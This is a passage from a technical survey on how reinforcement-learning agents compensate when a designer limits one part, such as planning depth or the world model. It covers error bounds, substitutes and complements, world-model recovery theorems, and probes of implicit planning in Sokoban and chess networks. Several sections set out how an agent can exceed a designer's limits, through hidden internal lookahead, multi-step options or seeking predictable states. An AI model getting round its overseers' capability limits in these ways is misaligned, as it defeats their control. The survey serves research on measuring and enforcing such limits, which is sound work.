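In the exact experiments, the simplified model nevertheless led to no loss of reward, even on the Tiger problem. But the controllers in those experiments could only follow a fixed sequence of actions, regardless of their observations. The best sequence for Tiger was to listen at every step, for a total reward of −10 over ten steps. Merging histories can hardly reduce the reward of an agent that ignores them, so this result is weak evidence about agents that act on their observations.

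#### Does the simpler model save time?

Nixon also compared the original and simplified models using a standard planning method that does take observations into account. In RockSample, the rock-collecting task from the section on planning horizons, the simplified model had 3 states instead of 257. Planning time fell from 0.092 to 0.004 seconds, with no loss of value. The plans covered only three steps, so this result doesn't show whether such a small model would be enough for a longer search.

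Nixon reports an overall speedup of 15 times, including the time to group the histories and build the simplified model. That implies a total of about 0.006 seconds. This total seems to exclude the time to measure the distances between histories, which took 0.48 seconds in another run on the same task with an even shorter horizon. With that time included, planning directly would have been about five times faster than using the simplified model.

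The exact method has the same difficulty on a larger scale in the Tiger problem. With a horizon of ten steps, it reduced 2,047 histories to 1,024 groups and took about 1,200 seconds, while planning without simplification took 1.1 seconds. The grouping doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent could reuse it for many objectives. But even if planning in the simplified model took no time, the agent would need more than a thousand objectives before the grouping saved time overall.

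Approximate methods are much faster. Nixon divided the ten-step horizon into two segments of five steps and grouped the histories in each segment separately. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a simpler family of controllers, this took 0.44 seconds instead of 287. However, the errors from the segments can add up, and an early error can grow in later segments.

Another shortcut is to make the observations coarser before grouping anything. Nixon reduced the four observations in a small grid, one for each quadrant, to "north" and "south", which cut the largest difference between histories by about half. If replacing an observation with its coarser version changes it by up to δ, the bound on the loss grows by L × T² × δ. Doubling the horizon T therefore requires observations four times as precise to keep the same guarantee.

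How far one can simplify the model also depends on the agent that will use it. In RockSample with a two-step horizon and a tolerance of 0.5, the histories formed three groups for controllers with one memory setting and five for controllers with up to two. An agent with more memory can detect more differences, so the same tolerance requires a more detailed model. A model detailed enough for an agent may be too coarse after its designer gives it more memory.

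## When limiting one part shifts work to another

Limiting one part of an agent can make the agent rely more on another part to compensate. But sometimes the agent instead stops using a part that was not limited, because that part no longer helps enough to justify using it.

### What a higher price guarantees

Suppose an agent has many possible set-ups. Set-up x earns a reward R(x), uses an amount c(x) of one part, such as lookahead, and incurs charges K(x) for everything else. If lookahead has a price of λ, the agent should maximise

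R(x) − K(x) − λ c(x)

Let x be the best set-up at price λ and y the best one at a higher price λ′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

R(x) − K(x) − λ c(x) ≥ R(y) − K(y) − λ c(y)

R(y) − K(y) − λ′ c(y) ≥ R(x) − K(x) − λ′ c(x)

If one adds the two lines, the rewards and the other charges cancel, which leaves

(λ′ − λ) (c(x) − c(y)) ≥ 0

Since λ′ is higher than λ, c(y) can't be larger than c(x). So a higher penalty on a part never increases its use at the optimum.

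This result holds for any task and any kind of part. But it applies only to the penalized quantity, and only to agents that have found their best set-up, which training doesn't guarantee. Use of the other parts can rise or fall, because the terms that involve them cancel.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if a higher price for one raises the demand for the other, and complements if it lowers that demand. The parts of an agent can also be substitutes or complements. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 with neither lookahead nor an accurate value function, 8 with either one alone and 9 with both. Using the value function carries a penalty of 2.

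| Parts in use | Reward | After charges, lookahead at 1 | After charges, lookahead at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookahead | 8 | **7** | 4 |
| Value function | 8 | 6 | **6** |
| Both | 9 | 6 | 3 |

When the penalty on lookahead is 1, the agent should use lookahead alone. Once the penalty rises above 2, the agent does better using the value function and no lookahead. It still earns a reward of 8, so the limit changes the agent's method without changing its reward.

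Now suppose that either part alone earns only 1, while both together still earn 9.

| Parts in use | Reward | After charges, lookahead at 1 | After charges, lookahead at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Lookahead | 1 | 0 | −7 |
| Value function | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 9 | **6** | −1 |

The agent uses both lookahead and the value function when the penalty on lookahead is 1. Once that penalty rises above 7, the agent uses neither, even though the penalty on the value function is still 2, and its reward falls from 9 to 0.

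One can tell substitutes from complements by comparing how much lookahead adds with and without the value function. In the substitutes example, lookahead adds 8 without the value function and 1 with it. In the complements example, it adds 1 without and 8 with. When each part is either on or off, this comparison is enough to show whether dropping lookahead makes the value function more or less worthwhile. If lookahead adds less when the value function is present, the value function also adds less when lookahead is present, so dropping lookahead makes the value function more worthwhile.

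Search and a value function can be substitutes in one agent and complements in another. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. An agent can find it with a ten-move search and no value function, or with one step of lookahead and a value function that is accurate everywhere, so either part can replace the other. Now suppose the search reaches only five moves, and the value function is accurate only within five moves of the goal and zero elsewhere. Neither part can guide the agent from the start to the goal alone, but together they can, because the search reaches states where the value function is accurate.

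### A value function that covers the rest of the future

A planner that stops after d steps can use a value function to estimate everything beyond them. How accurate must that estimate be to make up for a shorter search? Suppose the world model is correct, the value function is off by at most ε in any state, and the agent plans again after every move. For a planner that looks one step ahead, *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning with learned models, quotes a standard result:

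loss ≤ 2γε / (1−γ)

At each step, the planner may overvalue the action it picks by γε and undervalue the best one by the same amount, which explains the factor of 2. The mistake can recur at every step, which explains the division by 1−γ.

The result for deeper searches follows from this one. Searching d steps deep is the same as applying the Bellman update to the value function d−1 times and then looking one step ahead. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the planner in effect uses values with an error of at most γ^(d−1) ε. Substituting this for ε gives

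loss ≤ 2γ^d ε / (1−γ)

With γ at 0.95, the bound is 23.9ε for a depth of 10 and 38ε for a depth of 1. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.95⁹, or 0.63, so cutting the depth from 10 to 1 leaves the bound unchanged if the value function's error, ε, falls by 37 percent. With γ at 0.99, a 9 percent fall is enough, because the first ten steps then carry only a small share of the total discount weight.

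Search depth and value-function accuracy are substitutes in this bound. One more step of search lowers the bound by 2γ^d ε, so extra depth helps less when the value function is more accurate, and not at all when it is perfect. The bound doesn't capture the example with the goal ten moves away, where depth and accuracy are complements, because it measures accuracy only by the largest error in any state. In that example, that error is so large that the bound exceeds the most the agent could lose.

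#### How much better the value function must be

The figure of 37 percent depends on the agent replanning after every move. If it carries out all d planned steps before it plans again, it relies on the value function only once every d steps, and the bound becomes

loss ≤ 2γ^d ε / (1−γ^d)

The formula is different for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers agents that compute values backwards from the end of the episode, in blocks of d steps, with an error of at most ε in each update. Deeper lookahead requires fewer updates, so fewer errors add up. In an episode of N steps, the loss is at most 2Nε/d.

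| Agent | Bound at depth 10 | Bound at depth 1 | Fall in ε that makes up for the shorter search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans after every move, γ = 0.95 | 23.9ε | 38ε | 37% |
| Carries out the whole plan, γ = 0.95 | 3.0ε | 38ε | 92% |
| Episode of 100 steps, no discounting | 20ε | 200ε | 90% |

So the improvement needed can be modest or very large. All three formulas give worst-case bounds, so shortening an agent's search may still raise or lower its reward even if its bound stays the same.

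If the model has errors too, a shorter search can have an advantage. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses lookahead with an imperfect model, an imperfect value function and an incomplete search, in order to show that searching several steps ahead is more robust to some of these errors than looking one step ahead. In the version of the bound that *TD-M(PC)²* gives, the model's errors contribute

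[2ε_m / (1−γ^d)] × [R_max Σ tγᵗ + dγ^d V_max]

where the sum runs from t = 0 to d−1, ε_m measures how far the model's predictions for the next state can be from the truth, and V_max is the highest value the value function can give. If V_max is as high as the discount factor allows, R_max/(1−γ), the expression simplifies to 2γR_max ε_m/(1−γ)², which is the same at every depth. With γ at 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1, that is 760ε_m. But if rewards are rare and no state is worth more than 2, the contribution is 223ε_m at depth 10 and only 76ε_m at depth 1. In such a task, an agent that swaps lookahead for a good value function also relies less on its world model.

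### Storing the results of past planning

An agent can also plan during training and keep the results, as MuZero does in its policy network. A limit that applies only when the agent acts doesn't affect this earlier planning.

Suppose planning in some state has a penalty of 1 each time, and storing the answer has a one-off penalty of 3. Planning once and storing the answer has a total penalty of 4, which is lower than planning on every visit if the agent visits the state at least five times. If the penalty for planning rises to 4, planning once and storing the answer has a total penalty of 7, while planning on two visits has a penalty of 8, so storing is better from the second visit. The agent therefore plans less and stores answers for more states. It behaves as before in familiar states, but differently in states it has never met or when the environment changes and its stored answers are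 out of date.

The value function can store the results of past planning too. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies agents that alternate between choosing a policy by searching h steps ahead and updating their values. If the agent discards the rest of the search tree and updates its values in the usual way, they don't reliably get closer to the right answer. The paper proposes reusing the values that the search has already computed for the states one move ahead, so that each round shrinks the error by a factor of γ^h, apart from any noise in the updates.

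With γ at 0.95, a round of ten-step search multiplies the error by 0.60 and a round of one-step search multiplies it by 0.95, so ten rounds of one-step search reduce the error as much as one round of ten-step search. An agent with a strict depth limit can compensate with more training, unless the designer limits training too.

### Planning inside the network

Value iteration suggests how implicit planning could arise in a network with no built-in planner. Each sweep updates a cell's value using only the cells next to it, which is the kind of calculation a neural network layer can perform. A network with five suitable layers, or one that runs the same layer five times before each action, could carry the goal's value back to the start of the eleven-cell grid, which is as far as a depth-five search reaches.

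Capping or removing an agent's explicit planner does not stop its network from learning to look ahead if training rewards results that require lookahead. The number of layers and the number of times the network runs before each action limit how far ahead it can look, but the designer would have to set these limits on computation separately. An agent that appears to have a planning depth of zero may therefore plan ahead in practice. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test how it responds to new situations.

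### Longer steps

A planning depth of five means five steps, whether each step is a single move or a longer option. If each step is an option that lasts eight moves, such as walking to the next door, a five-step search covers forty moves. With four options to choose from at each step, it compares 1,024 sequences. A search over forty single moves, with four actions to choose from at each move, would compare about 10²⁴.

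The longer steps also make the value function less important, because they reach further ahead, where values are discounted more. At a discount factor of 0.95, a value has a weight of 0.77 five moves ahead and 0.13 forty moves ahead. But the agent needs good options and a world model that predicts where each one ends. It also can't find plans that its options rule out, such as stopping halfway to the door. Ho and colleagues describe abstraction as a trade-off between time spent learning and the quality of the solution. Here, the agent learns more so that it can plan less afterwards.

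A designer who wants to limit how far ahead an agent plans should count the moves or the time that a plan covers. Otherwise, an agent that learns its own options, which are actions that can span several moves, can plan further ahead without exceeding the depth limit.

### Choosing easier surroundings

An agent can also move to states where its limits matter less, instead of shifting work to another part of itself. In robust predictable control, for example, the penalty on unexpected observations encourages the agent to seek out predictable states.

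Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point per move. It can cross an open hall in ten moves or follow a corridor for twelve. Its world model predicts each move correctly 95 percent of the time in the hall and 99 percent of the time in the corridor. If the robot can look around after every move and correct its mistakes, the hall is better, scoring 10 points instead of 8.

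Now suppose the designer forces the robot to plan the whole route in advance and follow it blindly, and a single wrong prediction makes it miss its destination. The plan works 60 percent of the time in the hall and 89 percent in the corridor, so the expected totals are 2.0 and 5.7. The robot should now take the corridor, which recovers nearly half of the 8 points it would have lost in the hall, with the same world model and planner. A test that kept the robot in the hall would overstate the limit's effectiveness.

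### Separate prices for perception and action

In Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, both complements and substitutes arise from the same theory, depending on how the parts are connected. Their agent first turns the state S into a percept X, such as "large animal", and then chooses an action A on the basis of the percept alone. It pays separately for the information that each stage uses:

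maximise expected reward − λ_P I(S;X) − λ_A I(X;A)

The best solution for each stage has the same form as the solution for a single decision:

p(x|s) ∝ p(x) exp(G(s,x)/λ_P)

π(a|x) ∝ q(a) exp(r(x,a)/λ_A)

Here r(x,a) is the expected reward of an action given the percept, and G(s,x) is the reward the action stage gets in state s after percept x, minus its own information penalty. So the perception stage tends to produce percepts that the action stage can use well, and the action stage adapts to what those percepts reveal.

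A simulation illustrates this with a predator that meets animals of nine sizes, divided into small, medium and large groups. The predator can hunt the small and medium animals but has to flee from the large ones. The small group is the only one in which some hunting methods work best on a particular size.

With low penalties on information, 0.125 per bit for perception and 0.1 per bit for action, the percept carried about 2 bits. It distinguished each size of small animal but grouped all medium animals together and all large animals together, because the best response was the same within each group. Genewein and colleagues compared this with a hand-made sensor that reported the animal's size with some noise. The sensor also carried about 2 bits, but the agent using it earned less because some of that information didn't affect which action was best.

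Raising the penalty on action information from 0.1 to 1 per bit made different responses to small and medium animals no longer worthwhile, and the agent's percept stopped distinguishing them. It now separated only predators from prey. If all nine sizes are equally common, that distinction carries at most 0.92 bits, less than half as much as before, even though the penalty on perception had hardly changed. When perception was the more heavily penalised stage instead, the agent again used its bits to recognise the large animals.

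Perception and action are complements in this arrangement because all information about the state has to pass through both stages. A distinction that the action stage can't use isn't worth making. Genewein and colleagues found these solutions by repeating the updates until the results stopped changing, but they have no proof that this always leads to the best solution.

#### When there is a second path

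In another arrangement, the agent first picks a label for the state, which sets a default over actions, and then looks at the state again before choosing an action. The agent is penalized for both the information in the label and the extra information from the second look. The example is a medical system for six types of disease in three categories. It sorts patients with an automated test and sends them to specialists, who can take further measurements.

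Here the two stages are substitutes, so the one that needs fewer resources should supply all the information unless its capacity is too small. In that case, the other stage supplies the rest. For example, choosing the right treatment for each of the six types takes 2.6 bits. An automated test with three possible results can supply at most 1.58 bits, so the specialists have to supply about 1 bit. With six possible results, the test supplies all 2.6 bits.

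The division of work also depends on how often each disease occurs. With a small budget and all types equally common, the test identified the three categories, and the specialists used their whole budget to distinguish the two types of heart disease. When heart disease was more common, the best test identified those two types itself, and the specialists distinguished the two lung diseases.

A system can therefore exceed the limit a designer sets on each of its stages. Two stages that can each carry 1.58 bits can together carry 2.6 bits. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) relies on the same effect. It combines several decision-makers, each with a penalty on information, and uses a selector to choose which one acts, so that the group can solve problems that no single member could.

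Genewein and colleagues also give a general version with a separate penalty weight for each of the three kinds of information. If the penalty makes a second look at the state not worthwhile, the agent goes back to the chain of perception and action. Whether two parts are complements or substitutes can therefore depend on how heavily a third is penalized.

### Can a general agent do without a world model?

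When an agent has a single task, a designer can often limit its world model and let a well-trained policy make up for it. Q-learning, for example, has no world model. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this can't work for agents that are competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, because the policy of such an agent contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities.

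#### The assumptions

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can reach every state from every other state. The agent observes the full state, and its policy is deterministic.

The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. (This is different from planning depth, because a single subgoal can take many moves.)

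The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1−δ times the highest any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. The theorem doesn't assume anything about how the agent works or how it was trained.

#### Reading the model from the policy

Suppose someone wants to know the probability p that pressing a button opens a door. They let the agent choose whether to move left or right first, and then it has to press the button ten times. If it moved left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it moved right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The agent can take as long as it likes to return to the button between presses. Its first move shows which option it treats as more likely to succeed.

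If p is 0.3, an optimal agent moves right when k is 2, because the door has a 62 percent chance of opening more than twice. When k is 3, it moves left, because the door has a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times. The switch shows that p is around 0.3, and more presses narrow the range. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate p̂ satisfies

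|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / [(n−1)(1−δ)] )

An agent with δ at 0.1 and goals up to depth 101 reveals a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.075. An agent with δ at 0.9, which does a tenth as well as the best possible agent, reveals it just as accurately with goals up to depth 901. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If a transition's probability is 0.01, the first agent's error bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned about the transition at all.

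The bound also implies that limiting a general agent's world model limits its competence at long sequences of goals. Suppose the designer hides so much detail that the agent treats a transition with a probability of 0.5 as if it had a probability of 0.6. An estimate of that probability from the agent's policy would then be off by 0.1, which the bound allows only if (n−1)(1−δ) is at most 50. The agent therefore can't guarantee 90 percent of the best success rate on all goals with up to 57 subgoals, however good its planner or value function is.

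#### One-step goals

No similar result holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if a policy is optimal for every goal the agent must achieve with its next move, knowing the policy does not narrow the possible values of any transition probability.

The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If one action opens the door 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, it should take the first, and it would make the same choice if the numbers were 9 and 6 percent. If all actions have the same effect, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. The agent may still have learned a detailed world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

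#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents, but the method still worked because they did well on average.

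However, these agents had learned an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that one can recover the model from an agent's choices without looking inside the agent. It doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model has learned the same information. The evidence that it has is the proof, which applies only to agents that meet its demanding standard of competence.

#### Random policies and hidden states

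Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The policy can be random, as long as δ is below 0.5. The method can't work when δ is 0.5 or higher, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options in the button example would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic policy. For a probability of 0.5, δ of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, the error is at most 0.12 instead of 0.075.

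The result also holds when the agent can't fully see the state, even if its observations reveal nothing. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive but explains that the goals refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent needs to know the probability only for its first move. The goals have no time limit, so after that it can wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough.

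This makes the extension weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment, and that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. Both conditions usually apply to real agents.

Cifuentes also strengthens the original theorem. The button example offers a choice between many sequences of successes and failures, because the door can open three times out of ten in 120 different orders. He shows that choices between just two sequences are enough, such as a single success or several failures in a row. The agent then needs to be competent at far fewer goals, and for a goal depth n the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

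#### Information that no planner uses

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose an agent is a huge table that lists the right action for every state and every goal. The entries for the button example switch from "right" to "left" at k = 3, so anyone who reads them can work out that the door opens about 30 percent of the time. But the agent only looks up its next move, without calculating that probability or comparing two futures, so its planning depth is zero.

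The theorem therefore shows that an agent competent at many long goals must contain the information that planning would need, even if the designer removes its planner, but not that the agent will plan internally. Someone else could recover this information from the table and give it to a planner, which could then pursue goals that the table doesn't list.

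## Experiments on compensation between parts

The theory in the previous section describes when an agent should shift work from one part to another. Trained agents often fall short of the best solution, so experiments are needed to show whether they actually shift work this way. Few researchers have designed experiments to test this, and most of the evidence comes from studies of other questions, such as how a network solves puzzles or how people decide in a hurry.

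### What a test needs

A good test limits one part in some agents but not in otherwise identical ones, then measures how much both groups use their other parts. It also compares agents that perform equally well, because agents use their parts differently as they improve, even without limits.

Suppose agents with a cap on planning depth solve 60 percent of puzzles and have a policy complexity of 2 bits per decision, while agents without the cap solve 90 percent and have a policy complexity of 1.5 bits. The capped agents may be making up for lost lookahead with a more complex policy, or they may just be worse at the task. One can check by measuring the uncapped agents' policy complexity at the point in training when they solved 60 percent. If it was also 2 bits then, the cap doesn't explain the difference in complexity.

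Matching agents by performance can also mislead. If only a few limited agents ever do as well as the others, the comparison covers only those few, so one also needs to know what happened to the remaining limited agents.

Removing a part from a trained agent, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with their agent's flexible network, shows what that part was doing but not whether the other parts would compensate for its loss, because they get no chance to adjust.

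### Agents on a racetrack

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (Langer and Ay, 2022). Simulated agents with a round body and two wall sensors move around a racetrack. At each step, an agent goes forward fast, goes forward slowly, turns left or turns right. If it touches a wall, it gets stuck and can only turn on the spot until neither sensor detects a wall. Its success rate is the share of 20,000 steps in which it is not stuck.

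The agent's controller has two on-off units but receives three on-off signals, one from each of two sensors and one for contact with a wall, so it can't copy everything the agent senses. The agent has a world model, which predicts the next three signals from the controller's state and the chosen action. After every move, the learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to make contact with a wall less likely according to the world model. It also adjusts the world model to match the agent's experience.

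In a complete agent, the next state of each controller unit can depend on the previous states of both. Langer and Ay also built split agents, in which each unit receives the signals and its own previous state but nothing from the other unit. They measured how much the controller integrates information as

I(C¹ₜ₊₁; C²ₜ | C¹ₜ, Sₜ₊₁) + I(C²ₜ₊₁; C¹ₜ | C²ₜ, Sₜ₊₁)

where C¹ and C² are the two units and S stands for the signals. Each term is the information that one unit's past gives about the other's next state, beyond what the other's own past and the signals already reveal. In a split agent, the sum is always zero.

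The complexity of the world model is how much its predictions depend on the combination of the action and the controller's state. For example, if the agent hits a wall only when there is a wall ahead and it moves forward, neither fact alone is enough to predict the collision. Langer and Ay call this synergistic prediction. They calculate it as the divergence between the model's predictions and the closest predictions that keep every pairwise relationship but have no combined effect.

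For each sensor length, 1,000 agents of each kind started from random settings. An agent counted as successful if its success rate was above 16.8 percent, a cutoff that a third of the complete agents passed.

| Agents | Average success rate | Share of agents that were successful |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement, no learning | 7.95% | not reported |
| Complete | 15.21% | 33.3% |
| Split | 8.01% | 2.1% |

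Cutting the link between the two units removed 99 percent of what the agents gained by learning, so on average the split agents made up for almost none of the loss.

#### Adaptation or selection

The few successful split agents had much more complex world models than the successful complete agents. Langer and Ay conclude that the world model compensates by integrating the information that the split controller can't.

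This could be adaptation, in which the limit leads an agent to develop a more complex world model than it otherwise would. It could also be selection, in which perhaps one split agent in fifty starts from settings that lead to a complex world model with or without the limit, and only those agents succeed. The successful agents would then have complex world models even though the limit had not made any agent's model more complex.

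The comparison covers only successful agents, so it is consistent with both explanations. Selection probably plays some part, because if split agents could reliably shift the work to their world models, they wouldn't fail 98 percent of the time. Some of the 2.1 percent that succeeded may also have passed the cutoff by chance, but estimating how many would require knowing the share of randomly moving agents that passed it.

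The cutoff doesn't ensure equal performance either. Among the complete agents, the unsuccessful ones had more complex world models (0.10 to 0.15 on the synergy measure) than the successful ones (0.04 to 0.08). If the split agents only just passed the cutoff while many complete agents passed it easily, the split agents' lower performance could explain part of the difference.

A better test would start each pair of agents, one complete and one split, from the same random settings and track both world models through training. If the limit causes adaptation, the split agent's world model should become the more complex of the two in most pairs, including pairs where the split agent fails.

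#### Agents with an accurate world model

Langer and Ay also tested agents that didn't have to learn an internal world model. These agents used the statistics of their own experience directly, which Langer and Ay call a perfect world model.

| World model | Complete controller | Split controller | Gain from integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the agent | 15.21% | 8.01% | 7.20 points |
| Supplied to the agent | 33.83% | 33.69% | 0.14 points |

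Integration in the controller adds far less when the agent already has an accurate world model, so integration and the world model are substitutes by the test in the previous section. However, the agents with and without an accurate world model also used different versions of the learning algorithm, which may account for some of the difference.

The most successful third of the agents with supplied models barely used their controllers. Langer and Ay measured the controller's influence as the information its state gives about the next action beyond what the sensor signals give. By the end, this averaged only 0.0021, so the agents were mostly reacting directly to their sensors.

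In another version, the supplied world model stopped updating after a set number of steps, from 50 to the full 20,000, and the agents had to keep using it. Among successful agents, those with less accurate models used their controllers more, as expected if the controller compensates for a less accurate model.

But it again covers only successful agents and doesn't include success rates at each level of accuracy. Heavy use of the controller can also be a sign of failure. Among agents that had to learn a world model, a combined measure of the controller's integration and influence was about 15 times as high in the unsuccessful agents as in the successful ones.

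The timing of a limit also seems to matter. In the successful complete agents, integration rose over the first 400 steps and then fell steeply, while it stayed high in the unsuccessful ones. An agent may therefore need an integrated controller mainly while it is learning, much as MuZero needed search mainly during training in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments. If so, splitting the controller after training might do little harm.

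### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game with four boxes on an 8 by 8 grid, through model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. The agent has no built-in planner or world model.

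The design of the DRC network suits planning. The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It runs the layers three times before each move and carries their contents over to the next move.

#### Reading the plan

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for its square in one layer and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed the solution itself. These probes did far better than similar probes that received the puzzle itself as input.

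Together, the predictions form a map of arrows that usually connect boxes to targets. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, works on several routes at once, and replaces a route that turns out to be blocked.

They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. The probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately with each run, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

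#### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network holds but doesn't use. To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added patterns to the network's activity: the one that the probes associate with "never" on the squares of the short route, and the one for the first move along the long route at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

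| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, with random patterns | Route of a box | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied a lot, but the probes' patterns clearly worked better. Plans and the benefit from thinking time also appeared together during training. Among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million moves, those whose plans the probes could decode more accurately also solved more additional levels when given five steps to think.

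This is strong evidence that a network can plan without a built-in planner. It doesn't show that the lack of a planner caused the network to plan, because there was no comparison with a similar agent that had one. Testing this would require training the same network with and without a search algorithm attached, then comparing the internal plans at equal solve rates. If both networks planned equally well, the missing planner would not be the cause.

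Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in agents without the repeated runs and in an agent with a ResNet, a different kind of network. Agents can therefore still plan implicitly under at least one limit on computation, though these results don't show whether they compensated for that limit in some other way.

#### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed another network of the same design and were able to read its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels (32 in each of three layers), 59 hold the planned paths. A channel might be active, for example, on squares where a box will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels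 by 41.3 percent.

The network's weights extend each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes it. If two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

The agent can extend a path only if its weights encode which square each move leads to, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. So the agent learned some of a world model even though it was trained without one. The previous section's theorems would lead us to expect this from an agent with much broader competence.

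The same weights could also be used to adjust implicit planning. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it could hold longer paths and solve a 40 by 40 level. Reducing the weights might shorten the plans, which would give researchers a direct way to limit implicit planning.

The agent can also get more computation by waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues summarise earlier work on this network, which found that it often pauses for a few steps before acting and that its plans change faster during those pauses. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so pausing gives it more computation but less reward. If a designer allowed fewer runs per move, the agent might pause more often.

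#### Can other researchers find the plans?

A test for compensation must be able to detect implicit planning. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) asked a group of AI research agents whether the Sokoban agent plans. The group had no access to Bush and colleagues' results or the internet. (Chung worked on both papers.) Over three runs, it recovered an average of 75.8 percent of 11 findings. It was best at finding where the network represents future moves and less successful at changing the plans or explaining how they form. It did not discover that the network searches from both ends. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 percent of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for. A failure to find planning is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't plan.

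### Chess without search

Chess programs make it easy to limit planning, because one can turn off the search and let the network choose moves alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared two well-known programs with and without search, and also trained their own networks, which never search. The table gives ratings from their tournament, on a scale where a player rated 400 above an opponent scores about 91 percent of the points against them.

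| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Both programs lose at least 440 points when search is turned off, but their networks had been trained to work with search and got no further training to adjust to its absence.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess networks without search from the start, so the networks could adjust to its absence. Stockfish 16, a strong program that uses search, rated 15.3 billion moves from positions in 10 million human games, and the networks learned to predict these ratings. A network plays by rating every legal move and choosing the one with the highest rating.

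The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2,299 in the tournament and, on a different scale, a grandmaster-level 2,895 against people in online blitz games. Networks with 9 million and 136 million parameters reached 2,025 and 2,259 in the tournament, so a larger network makes up for more of the missing search, with diminishing returns. The largest was still 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish that had provided its training data, a gap at which its expected score against Stockfish is about 9 percent of the available game points.

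These results show that a network can store much of what a search would find, and how much planning can be moved into training. The network simulates no moves when it plays, but Stockfish used about 8,864 days (24 years) of computing time to produce the ratings. The comparison is a weak test of compensation because the programs differ in design, training and strength. It also doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally or only recognises good moves.

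#### Look-ahead inside the network

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's policy network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends their analysis to longer move sequences and to alternative moves.

Leela normally plays with a search, and its policy network is trained to predict the moves the search favors. The network's internal look-ahead therefore developed in a program that already had a planner. This suggests that implicit planning can arise whenever a network is trained to predict a planner's choices, not only when a planner is missing.

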